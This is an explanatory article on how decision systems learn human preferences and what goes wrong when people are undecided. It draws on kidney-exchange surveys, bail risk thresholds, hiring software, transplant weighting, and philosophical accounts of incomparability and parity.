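# Learning human preferences for AI decision systems when people are undecided

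## What is a learned preference, and when is a preference incomplete?

A learned preference is a computer's estimate of what a person would choose, based on choices the person has already made. Researchers want such estimates for decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or advises those who make them. Courts use these systems to set bail, companies use them to hire, and transplant programmes use them to allocate organs, as McElfresh, Chan and colleagues noted in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), a study of people who would rather not choose. These decisions involve values as well as facts. There is no agreed formula for who should get a kidney, for example, so programmers have none to put into the software. One response is to present the dilemmas to many people and have the software generalise from their answers.

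The standard methods for learning preferences assume that people have an answer. But quite a few people would rather not choose when asked which of two patients should get a single kidney, and the methods have no good way to represent that response.

### From people to machine

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues laid out the procedure in four steps in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), using self-driving cars as their case. The first step is elicitation, which means collecting people's preferences. Visitors to the Moral Machine website compared pairs of unavoidable crashes and said which was less bad; 1,303,778 of them made 18,254,285 comparisons. Second, a learning algorithm fits a preference model to each visitor's answers, which predicts what that visitor would choose in any crash, including ones they never saw. Third, the researchers merge the individual models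 into one summary model. Fourth, when a car meets a real dilemma, the summary model represents all the visitors and a voting rule picks the outcome. Noothigattu and colleagues reserve this last step for cases in which every technical means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't specify what to do.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), a second team, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, learned people's preferences and aggregated them (combined them into one ranking) in a single step. They worked on kidney exchanges, where patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them trade donors with one another. An algorithm searches for the set of trades that yields the most transplants, but sometimes several sets tie. The team asked 289 people to compare eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs, fitted a single model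 to all 8,092 answers, and used the resulting scores to break ties. In a simulation of five years of matching, the modified algorithm found kidneys for the highest-scoring kind of patient nearly twice as often as for the lowest, whereas the unmodified algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every kind. The team called this a proof of concept and advised against using its weights on real patients.

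### Preference relations and utility functions

Both projects rest on older ideas from economics. A preference relation records, for every pair of options, whether a person considers the first at least as good as the second, the second at least as good as the first, both, or neither. If both are true, she is indifferent, meaning the options are equally good to her. If only one is true, she has a strict preference. If neither is true, the options are incomparable to her.

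Her preferences are complete if "neither" never turns up, and incomplete if it does. They are transitive if they chain: whenever she holds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also holds A at least as good as C. (McElfresh and colleagues use "complete" more loosely, for a person who always gives exactly one of three responses: the first option, the second, or indecision.)

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options and equal numbers for options the person is indifferent between. Anyone with complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options has a utility function, because you can rank the options from worst to best, let ties share a place, and use each option's place as its number. Infinite sets need some extra conditions.

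Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a utility function of this kind compares every pair of options. It therefore cannot represent the preferences of a person who finds some options incomparable. A researcher who fits such a function to her answers has assumed, before reading any of them, that her preferences are complete.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because a person in either state may say she can't choose. Philosophers and economists distinguish them by slightly improving one option and checking whether she now prefers it. Suppose someone can't choose between two patients, then learns that one of them drinks a little less than she thought. If she was indifferent, she will now prefer that patient. But if one patient has a small child, the other has decades more to live, and she has no way of weighing these against each other, the small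 difference in drinking may well leave her still unable to choose.

Unwillingness to answer and random error also look much like an incomplete preference from outside. A person may know whom she favours but refuse to say, or refuse to consider the question at all; McElfresh and colleagues cite research in moral psychology on people who do not want to "play god". Random error occurs when she has a preference but on some occasion answers against it because she misread the screen or was tired.

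From here on, "indecision" means the observable behaviour of not choosing when the format allows it, whatever the cause. In a forced choice, respondents must pick one of two options, so they cannot show indecision, and every state of mind described in the last two paragraphs is recorded as a choice of A or B.

### One kidney, two patients

Much of the direct evidence on indecision comes from one survey question. Participants in the studies by McElfresh and colleagues, all of them workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform in the United States, first read that a single kidney is available. The patient who receives it will have an operation that almost always succeeds; the other stays on dialysis and will probably die within a year. Then they see Patient A on the left and Patient B on the right, with three facts about each: age, drinks per day before diagnosis, and number of dependent children.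 In the larger of the two studies each participant worked through 40 such pairs. A computer drew the patients at random, with ages from 25 to 70, one to five drinks, and up to two dependents. One group could answer "flip a coin" instead of naming a patient. The other group could not. (The main text of *Indecision Modeling* gives the drinks as weekly, but the survey's own wording is "per day".)

Freedman and colleagues described eight fictional patients by age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission). They had first asked 100 other people what a fair policy should consider. Age came up 80 times, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Dependents came up only 18 times, so that version left out children. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave the same participants kidney comparisons on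 ten occasions over two weeks. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers built one pair of patients individually for each participant, using two features the participant had called relevant. Each feature favoured a different patient, to make the choice hard.

The choices were hypothetical, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The participants were mostly not the doctors, donors and patients whose views a real exchange would have to consult. However, the task presents a moral choice simple enough to write as arithmetic.

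### A worked example

Take a utility function with made-up weights:

utility = −0.04 × age − 0.3 × drinks + 0.5 × dependents

The signs follow the general pattern McElfresh and colleagues found, in which people favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents. The sizes are only illustrative.

Patient A is 35, has three drinks a day and has no dependents, so A's utility is −1.4 − 0.9 + 0 = −2.3. Patient B is 55, has one drink a day and has one dependent, so B's utility is −2.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = −2.0. B's utility is 0.3 higher. Only this difference matters, because adding 10 to every patient's utility would make both values positive without changing any comparison.

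Read strictly, a utility function implies that this person picks B every time. Real answers are never so regular, and the usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its lead in utility:

P(B over A) = e^u(B) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(B) − u(A)))

In the formula, u is utility and e is about 2.718. A lead of 0.3 gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), which is 1 / 1.741, or about 57%. A lead of zero gives 50%, a lead of 1 about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

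Freedman and colleagues write the same model with positive scores in place of utilities, where a score is e raised to the power of the utility. The chance of choosing B is then B's score divided by the sum of the two scores. In practice, a researcher estimates the scores by finding the values that make the recorded answers most probable. The paper's toy case has three patients and 100 answers per pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, while b beats c 58 times. With a's score fixed at 1.00, the best fit is 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. The model then predicts 64%, 71% and 59%, which is close but not exact because two adjustable numbers have to fit three percentages.

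A probability of this sort does not measure how much more one option is worth than another. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people choose to save a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean saving the young one is worth nine times as much.

### Four ways to reach 57%

Suppose a researcher collects 100 forced choices between patients A and B, and 57 of them favor B. What sort of people gave those answers?

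Perhaps there was only one person. On balance she thinks B has the slightly better claim, but her judgement shifts a little from day to day, and on 43 occasions she favours A. This is the usual reading of the Bradley–Terry model, and on this reading the 57% measures how large her preference is compared with the noise in her judgement.

Or she may find the patients exactly equal and click on either one arbitrarily. We would then expect her to choose B about 50 times in 100 rather than 57, but a fair coin gives 57 or more heads in 100 tosses about one time in ten. A slight habit of clicking on the right-hand patient would also produce this result if B always appears on the right. Freedman and colleagues guarded against such habits by reversing the order of the patients on the screen for half of their participants.

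A person who cannot compare A and B can produce nearly the same split of choices. Suppose she judges them by two separate standards. By age alone, A leads by 0.8. By drinking and dependents together, B leads by 1.1. She has no fixed exchange rate between the standards, so she weighs them afresh each time the survey makes her choose. The weight on age is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other standard gets the rest. A wins only when the weight on age exceeds 1.1/1.9, or 0.58. She therefore picks B about 58 times in 100, within a point of the model's figure, without ever making a mistake. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved a more careful version of this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). In their version, the weight stays close to a usual value, and the answers the learning machine receives look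 like those of someone with a single standard and some noise.

Finally, the answers may come from 100 different people, of whom 57 firmly favour B and 43 firmly favour A, and all would answer the same way tomorrow. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), Freedman pointed out this kind of disagreement as a problem in the data from her own earlier project. The pooled scores always put a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks ahead of one who drinks heavily, although participants had sometimes chosen the other way.

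The model can't tell these cases apart because it receives only the count. If p is the chance of B, the probability of any particular sequence of 57 B's and 43 A's is p^57 × (1 − p)^43, no matter who made the choices. That expression peaks at p = 0.57, which corresponds to a utility lead of about 0.28, so the model assigns the same lead to the waverer, the indifferent person, the person with two standards and the divided crowd. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affected an answer but never reached the model, such as who gave it, which standard that person had in mind, or a passing lapse.

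More data of the same kind helps only a little. A count of 5,700 out of 10,000 would rule out the fair coin but not the other explanations. Different questions would help more. Asking the same person twice would reveal a divided crowd. A small improvement to one patient would help to separate indifference from incomparability, and a third button would also help, at least in part. Answers to many different pairs may also show some sign of incomparability, since a person with two standards should answer less consistently where the standards conflict, but the basic Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for that.

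The 57% matters most when a decision system acts on it. When Freedman and colleagues replaced their fitted scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the simulated exchange matched almost the same proportions of each kind of patient, so the result depended almost entirely on the ranking. When a tie comes down to our two patients, B therefore gets the kidney, just as he would if 94% had chosen him. The waverer probably has little reason to object. But the 43 people who favoured A lose every such tie, and the system settles a question that the person who could not compare the patients had left open.

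Chatbots raise the same difficulty. Developers train them partly with reward models, which are preference models that score replies, and many of these use the Bradley–Terry formula. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted pairs of replies by how much human annotators had agreed about them. The reward models it tested favoured one reply about as strongly when the annotators had split as when they had agreed.

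## Why do decisions in courts, hiring and medicine depend on accurate preferences?

Surveys like the kidney one are still rare outside research, and most decision systems get their values in other ways. In American bail courts, software estimates how risky it would be to release someone, and local officials decide how much risk is too much. In hiring, vendors and employers choose the criteria, or the software infers them from recruiters' past decisions. Committees set the priorities for organ transplants, though in the United States they have sometimes asked the public first. All of these systems depend on somebody's preferences, because a prediction alone doesn't determine what to do.

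### How much risk justifies detention?

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial. Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions get help from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. As Imai, Shin and colleagues explain in *Triage Score* (2026), it works in two stages. First, a formula shared by all jurisdictions uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal record to predict three risks. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. Then a "Decision Making Framework" turns these results into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring. Value judgements enter at this second stage, where each jurisdiction uses its own framework to reflect local circumstances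 and values.

How should a framework get from a risk to a recommendation? Suppose the judge has only two options, detention and release, and can make two mistakes. A wrongful release lets out someone who then commits a crime. A needless detention locks up someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Let W be the harm of a wrongful release, N the harm of a needless detention, and p the chance that this defendant would commit a crime if released. Correct decisions do no harm. (These are the costs that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues use in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) to judge bail decisions.)

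Release does harm only if the defendant goes on to offend, so its expected harm is p × W. Detention does harm only if the defendant would not have offended, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × N. Detention is therefore the less harmful option when

(1 − p) × N < p × W

Now divide both sides by W, and write r for N/W, which is the harm of a needless detention divided by the harm of a wrongful release. The condition becomes (1 − p) × r < p, which rearranges to

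p > r / (1 + r)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, r is 1 and the judge should detain anyone whose risk exceeds 50%. If a needless detention is four times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 80%. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer is about criminal trials, but applied here it would make r equal to 10 and the threshold 91%. We can't learn r from arrest data, because it depends on what people care about.

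Suppose people surveyed about r are sure only that it lies between 1 and 10, meaning that jailing a harmless person is at least as bad as releasing a dangerous one, but no more than ten times as bad. The threshold then lies anywhere from 0.50 to 0.91. Defendants with a risk below 0.50 should go home and those with a risk above 0.91 should stay in jail whatever r is, but the right decision for anyone in between depends on where r falls in its range. A defendant with a risk of 0.60, for example, should stay in jail if r is below 1.5 and go home if it is above.

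Software that needs a single threshold will use one even when people are undecided. Suppose its designers set r, the harm of a needless detention relative to a wrongful release, at 1, when people would have settled on 4 after more thought. If 100 defendants each have a 60% risk, detaining them all means 40 needless detentions, and releasing them all means 60 wrongful releases. Detention looks better when r is 1, by 40 to 60, but when r is 4 the needless detentions count as 160, more than twice the harm of release.

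More accurate risk estimates would not fix this mistake, because the 60% estimate was already accurate. Predictions that could separate the 60 people who will offend from the 40 who won't would help, since nobody would be left in the disputed band. But a score with six levels is much too coarse for that.

The width of the band is also a poor measure of how many people are in it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed data from Dane County, Wisconsin, in an earlier version of their paper. In those data, 25% of defendants had a new arrest, 18% missed a court date and 5% had a new arrest for violence. These figures include people who had to post bail, so they are only a rough guide to the risk of release. Still, they suggest that most defendants' risk is well below 50%, so a public that put r between 1 and 10 would probably agree to release them. If the public instead put r between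 0.1 and 1, the band would run from 0.09 to 0.50 and probably contain most of the people who come before the court.

We can't infer r directly from judges' decisions. The Dane County judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases, which would be hard to reconcile with an r above 1 if cash bail always meant detention and a new arrest were the only concern. But some defendants pay the bail and go home, so cash bail does less harm on average than detention, and a judge may care much more about some crimes than others.

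### What judges do with the scores

Judges are free to ignore the PSA's recommendation, so a badly chosen threshold does damage only if they follow it. The Dane County data come from a randomised trial of whether seeing the PSA changes judges' decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the PSA. The judge always had other information too.

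It is hard to tell whether the PSA improved the decisions, because nobody can observe what people who had to post bail would have done if the judge had simply released them. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the randomisation to compare mistakes in cases with and without the PSA, without knowing the total in either group. Harmless defendants should be equally common in both groups, so if the judge released more of them in one group, the judge must have imposed needless bail on correspondingly fewer.

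In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the researchers found no significant improvement in the overall rate of mistakes. The recommendation did have some influence, since the judge disagreed with the PSA in about 25% of cases after seeing it, compared with 30% of cases without seeing it. Following the PSA automatically would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. So would following the decisions of Llama 3, Meta's language model, which the researchers gave the same facts.

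Whether the judge is better than the PSA also depends on r, with needless cash bail now in place of needless detention. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100, and none made the PSA clearly better. When the outcome was a new arrest, the judge was clearly better if r was at least 1.78, and below that neither was clearly better. The 2024 version puts the cut-off at 1.63 for missed court dates and at 0.35 for violent crime. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad (r = 1) can therefore prefer the judge with some confidence if they are worried about violence, but not if they are worried about missed court dates.

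A second trial, in four Utah counties, went differently because the judges there were harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the PSA and 23.6% when they did. Even then, in 46.1% of cases the PSA recommended release but the judge set cash bail.

Whether the extra leniency was an improvement depends on the costs assigned to cash bail and to crime. Imai and colleagues tried a grid of possible costs and marked where decisions made with the PSA were better, where decisions made without it were better, and where the data were inconclusive. As the cost of cash bail rises, decisions made with the PSA are better over more of the grid. Nobody had asked the public or the judges what costs they would assign, and the researchers say that practical use would require eliciting these costs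 carefully.

Imai and colleagues also object to risk scores of this kind in general, and their objection applies to the threshold rule above. The rule treats detention as a success whenever the defendant would otherwise have offended. But cash bail prevents only some crimes, and it may even cause a few. They sort defendants into four types: those who would not be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested only without bail, and those who would be rearrested only with it. A risk score describes what happens after release, so it can't separate defendants whom bail would stop from those who would be rearrested regardless.

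In the simplest version of the approach, a crime counts as a loss of 1 whatever the judge decided, and setting cash bail adds a loss of c. Let p be the chance of a crime if the defendant is released, and q the chance under bail. The expected loss is p for release and c + q for bail, so bail is worthwhile only if p − q > c. Suppose two defendants both have a 40% risk if released, and bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% and the second one's to 35%. If c is 0.2, the judge should set bail for the first and release the second, although their risk scores are identical.

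A jurisdiction might also regard it as a separate wrong to impose bail on someone who would have been fine without it, and the framework can include a penalty for that. However, each such refinement adds another number that someone has to supply. A survey would then have to estimate several uncertain quantities instead of r alone, and people may be undecided about each of them.

AI tools may so far have had less practical effect in court than the debate about them suggests. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence on artificial intelligence in judicial decisions and concluded that it has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. But a judge who sets a tool's recommendation aside still has to weigh the risk of being too harsh against the risk of being too lenient. The judge then does this in private, where no one can check it against what the public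 wants.

### Hiring software learns from recruiters

A court can at least count rearrests, but employers have no equally obvious outcome to count. A "good hire" might be someone who performs well, stays for years or is liked by colleagues. Choosing between these is a value judgement that employers must make before they can predict who will be a good hire.

Employers use software to screen out applicants and rank the rest. Some of it applies rules the employer sets, such as a required licence or a minimum number of years' experience. Other software learns from past applications and recruiters' decisions on them, which the vendor or employer supplies, and scores new applicants by how closely they resemble the people who got through. The preferences it learns come from recruiters who were trying to fill a particular job and didn't know that their decisions would be used to score later applicants.

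Software that copies recruiters' decisions also copies their prejudices. In the 2010s, Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and abandoned it after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

Indecision causes a less familiar problem, which is that a tie-breaker can look like a strong preference in a fitted model. Imagine a recruiter who often can't choose between two applicants but has to shortlist one. She tends to take the one who went to her own university, not because she thinks it matters much, but to get the list finished. Suppose she does this in 80 of 100 such pairs. She then picks her university four times as often as the alternative, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices gives it a utility lead of ln 4, or about 1.39. If a year of experience is worth 0.35 in the same model, her university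 is worth about four years of experience.

The recruiter would never have made that trade. If the data also include many pairs in which one applicant was clearly better, the estimated weight on her university will fall, because the university made no difference to her choices in those pairs. It is unlikely to fall to zero, because a model that adds up fixed weights cannot represent a feature that counts only when everything else is equal. Applicants from other universities then lose out, even when the recruiter would easily have chosen them.

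Courts have begun to consider who is responsible for criteria like these. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large vendor of recruiting software, alleging that its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was acting as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025, she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

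The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as "high-risk" and sets requirements for its data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Rules like these can forbid certain criteria and require an employer to keep records of the others. They don't specify how many years of experience a degree is worth, so the employer, the vendor, or whichever recruiters produced the training data must make that judgement.

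### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Doctors use risk scores much as judges do, for instance to decide whom to admit to intensive care. The same threshold rule applies, but the two errors are needless treatment and missed illness instead of needless detention and wrongful release. Often the patient can say how she weighs these errors. That doesn't work for allocating a scarce organ, because giving it to one patient denies it to another, and neither can speak for both.

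In most kidney exchanges, a committee sets the priorities in what Freedman and colleagues call an ad hoc way. Their study tried to get the priorities from surveys instead. The first of its two surveys asked participants to say in their own words what a fair policy should and shouldn't consider. Two coders sorted the answers into categories, and the team removed anything the algorithm already took into account, such as medical compatibility. Most participants thought it was unacceptable to consider race. The team kept age, health problems that people generally regard as within the patient's control (represented by drinking), and other health problems (represented by skin cancer).

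The table shows how often participants in the second survey chose each of the eight patients, across all pairs that included that patient, and each patient's fitted Bradley–Terry score.

| Patient | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
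| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The model gives the first patient a 99.7% chance of being chosen over the last. Other comparisons are closer. The 30-year-old heavy drinker and the 70-year-old who rarely drinks are both otherwise healthy, and the younger patient's chance of being chosen is 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%.

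The team also fitted a simpler model with one weight for each of the three facts. Its printed scores rank the heavy drinker of 30 above the 30-year-old with past cancer, the reverse of their order in the table. This is almost certainly a labelling error, because in this kind of model the score of a patient with two drawbacks is the product of the scores of the two patients who each have one of them, and the printed scores fit that rule only if some rows are swapped. With the labels corrected, both models rank the eight patients identically.

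Freedman and colleagues then built the scores into the matching algorithm, which now runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of trades that reach that number, the second run picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. For example, a patient with blood type A may have a donor with type B, while two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first patient can trade with only one of them, and either trade allows two transplants, so the algorithm chooses the type B patient with the higher score.

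The scores never override the number of patients helped. The algorithm chooses a three-way trade over a two-way trade even if the two-way trade includes the highest-scoring patient. The team insisted on this because survey respondents had only compared one patient with another, and had not said whether one healthy 30-year-old should outweigh two older patients.

When scores are added up, the choice of numbers can change which set of trades wins, even if the ranking of patients stays the same. Suppose two sets differ in only two patients. One set includes the patient at the top of the table and the patient at the bottom, whose scores total 1.003. The other includes two 30-year-olds with past cancer, whose scores total 0.472, so the first set wins. With the team's evenly spaced scores, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, so the second set wins. The choice of numbers made very little difference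 in the simulations, so cases like this must have been uncommon or have mostly cancelled out. They could matter more in an exchange with a different mix of patients.

The scores affected almost entirely the patients who were already hard to match. Patients with blood type O can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB can give only to a type AB patient, so patient–donor pairs with either problem have few suitable trades. Among these pairs, the scores sharply raised the chances of the favoured patients and lowered the chances of the others. Everyone else was matched at roughly the same high rate as before, whatever their age or drinking habits.

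So the value judgement affects a minority of patients, and blood type determines which ones. The survey is unlikely to do much harm to a 70-year-old with an easily matched blood type, but one with type O loses ties to a 30-year-old heavy drinker, based on that 60%, and has few other chances of a trade.

### Asking the public about transplant priorities

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American system for organs from deceased donors, has gone further than kidney exchanges in consulting people. It has been moving to continuous distribution, which gives every candidate a single score made up of points for different goals. To help decide how many points each goal should carry, it invited the public, including patients and transplant professionals, to compare the goals in pairs.

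The method is the analytic hierarchy process. A respondent sees two goals, says which is more important, and rates by how much on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Each rating is treated as a ratio, so a 2 means twice as important. Suppose a respondent rates medical urgency as twice as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as short travel, and survival as three times as important as short travel. These answers are consistent, because 2 × 3 = 6, and they give weights of 60% for urgency, 30% for survival and 10% for travel.

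Now suppose she can't compare urgency with survival at all. The scale has no option for that, so the natural choice is 1. If her other two answers stay the same, the three are no longer consistent. The usual remedy is to average them by multiplying each goal's three ratios (counting its ratio to itself as 1), taking the cube root, and scaling the results to add up to 100%. The weights come out at about 50%, 40% and 10%. Ten percentage points have moved from urgency to survival because she was undecided, just as they would have if she had firmly believed the two were equal.

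OPTN committees used the public's answers as one input, alongside simulations of what different weights would do, and the committees and the network's board chose the final policy. The new system took effect first for lungs, in March 2023. A lung candidate could get up to 25 points out of 100 for medical urgency, up to 25 for expected survival after the transplant, and 20 for being a child, with the rest divided among factors such as blood type and travel. The network ran a similar exercise for kidneys and pancreases in 2022, but had not moved either organ to the new system by the start of 2025.

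## What can it mean when someone does not choose?

A respondent who can't compare medical urgency with survival will probably call them equally important on the transplant network's scale. Whether that answer misrepresents her depends on why she can't choose, and there are about ten proposed explanations. Philosophers have mostly asked how the options compare, while psychologists have asked what stops a person from picking one. Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same answer.

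### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a hospital manager has two finalists for a pharmacist's job. Ana has fifteen years' experience. Ben has only three, but he designed a system that halved prescribing errors at his last hospital. The manager can't say either is better. Then she learns that Ana has just passed a short first-aid course. This makes Ana a slightly stronger candidate, but the manager still can't choose.

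If she is right to be undecided both times, Ana and Ben were never equally good:

1. Ana is neither better nor worse than Ben for this job.
2. Ana with the first-aid certificate is better than Ana without it.
3. Ana with the certificate is not better than Ben.
4. If Ana and Ben had been equally good, anyone better than Ana would also be better than Ben. Ana with the certificate would then be better than Ben, which contradicts step 3. So they were not equally good.

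The philosopher Joseph Raz made this argument in 1986 about a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. A version about preferences is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* (revised by Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh in 2025), Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

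Steps 1 and 3 are the weak points. The manager knows that she can't identify a better candidate, but it doesn't follow that neither candidate is better.

### Ignorance and unnoticed differences

Perhaps Ben is better and the manager can't tell. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that he is better, and the certificate lowers it to 49%. She still doesn't know who is better, so her indecision doesn't show whether the two were equal.

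This reply works well for the question of who is better, but less well for the question of whom to hire. If her best guess is that the candidates are equally good, the certificate gives her a reason to hire Ana, however unsure she is. She can stay undecided about whom to hire only if she has no best guess precise enough for the certificate to settle the choice. In that case, her preferences are incomplete even if one candidate really is better.

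More information helps with only some kinds of ignorance. A doctor who doesn't know which of two patients would live longer with a new kidney can order tests. But she may know all the medical facts and still not know how to weigh a longer life for one patient against the other's having young children, and more tests won't help her decide. Respondents in the kidney surveys saw only three facts about each patient, so some of them may have wanted to know more before choosing.

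Another possibility is that the difference between the options is too small to notice. In 1956 Luce, a mathematical psychologist, described such preferences, which he called semiorders. Each option has a utility, but the person notices a difference in utility only when it exceeds some threshold. In the worked example earlier, each extra year of age lowered a patient's utility by 0.04. If a respondent overlooks any difference up to 0.25, she can't choose between otherwise identical patients aged 50 and 54, who are 0.16 apart, or between patients aged 54 and 58. But the patients aged 50 and 58 are 0.32 apart, so she prefers the younger one. That couldn't happen if being undecided meant that two patients were equal, because two patients who are both equal to a third are equal to each other.

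A semiorder, which assumes a fixed threshold t for noticing differences, can explain why the manager is still undecided after one improvement to Ana, but not after two if she would notice each on its own. Since the manager is undecided at the start, Ana is at most t behind Ben. The first noticeable improvement adds more than t, which puts Ana ahead, though perhaps by too little to notice. The second puts her ahead by more than t, so a manager with a fixed threshold would now prefer her.

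Differences are plausibly harder to notice between two people as unlike as Ana and Ben than between two versions of Ana. But an account that allows for this no longer has a single threshold, and it starts to closely resemble incomparability.

### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Raz accepts the argument's conclusion. He holds that neither option is better, that they are not equal, and that there is nothing more to say about how they compare. The harms weighed in bail decisions are a possible example. A judge may be unable to say whether a month of needless detention is worse than a burglary that detention would have prevented. If the detention were three days shorter, she would think it less bad, but she might still be unable to say which is worse.

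Raz also thinks that refusing to compare two things can be part of valuing them properly. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that a person is capable of that kind of companionship only if they regard it as incomparable with money, rather than as worth more. A survey respondent who objects to weighing one patient's drinking against another patient's children may be reacting similarly, and she would probably deny that she had called the patients equal.

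Ruth Chang agrees with Raz that such options are not equal, but denies that they are incomparable. She uses "incomparable" more narrowly than economists do, for options that stand in no positive relation at all. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative, and their work is so different that calling them exactly equal would be odd, yet it doesn't seem senseless to compare them.

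To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly worse than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor because he is better. Each step back up the line is a small difference in a single respect, and Chang thinks such a difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

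Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but if you take enough, the heap is gone. Similarly, it may seem that no single step up the line makes Mozart incomparable with the next sculptor, although he is incomparable with the one at the top.

*Indecision Modeling* mistakenly cites Chang's paper for the idea that people are undecided when the difference between two options is too small. Mozart and Michelangelo are not too similar to tell apart, and parity is not a kind of equality. Luce's semiorders match the small-difference idea much better. A semiorder in effect gives every option a range of values of the same width, and the person is undecided when two ranges overlap. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that ranges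 of value cannot represent parity. The mistake doesn't affect the equations in *Indecision Modeling*, but a good fit for the small-difference model would not be evidence of parity.

John Broome attributes such indecision to the vagueness of the word "better". Suppose a family court has to decide which parent would be better for a child. Just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, there may be no exact point at which one parent becomes better than the other. In a borderline case it is neither true nor false that the mother would be better, and this may still be so if the father starts coming home half an hour earlier. Raz, by contrast, would say it is false that she is better and also false that he is. The manager's indecision about Ana and Ben fits either account, as Nicolas Espinoza points out in *The small improvement argument* (2008).

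Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. If there were cases in which neither parent is better and they are not equal, the boundary around those cases would surely be blurred. At the boundary it would be false that the father is better, but not quite false that the mother is. By Broome's "collapsing principle", the mother is then better, because there is something to be said for her claim and nothing for his. But then the boundary would be sharp after all, so Broome concludes that there are no such cases. Other philosophers have produced many counterexamples to the principle, which weaken his argument according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Vagueness is still the simpler explanation, because everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague.

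### What stops people from choosing

Psychologists have studied indecision by changing the options and counting how many people put off the choice. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir did this in *Choice under Conflict* (1992), and *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes the experiments in detail.

In one of them, participants looked through a list of 12 gambles. Some were then offered a 65% chance of $15 or a 30% chance of $35, a trade-off between better odds and a bigger prize. Others were offered a 65% chance of $15 or a 65% chance of $14, where the $15 gamble dominates. Anyone could pay $1 to add a gamble drawn at random from the list. A parallel experiment used student flats that differed in rent and distance from campus, and participants who kept looking ran some risk of losing a flat. On average, participants asked for another option 64% of the time when the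 options conflicted and 40% of the time when one dominated.

People who simply took the most valuable option would not behave like this. Both groups could take the $15 gamble, so the best option the group facing a conflict already had was at least as good as the other group's, and they had no more to gain from looking further.

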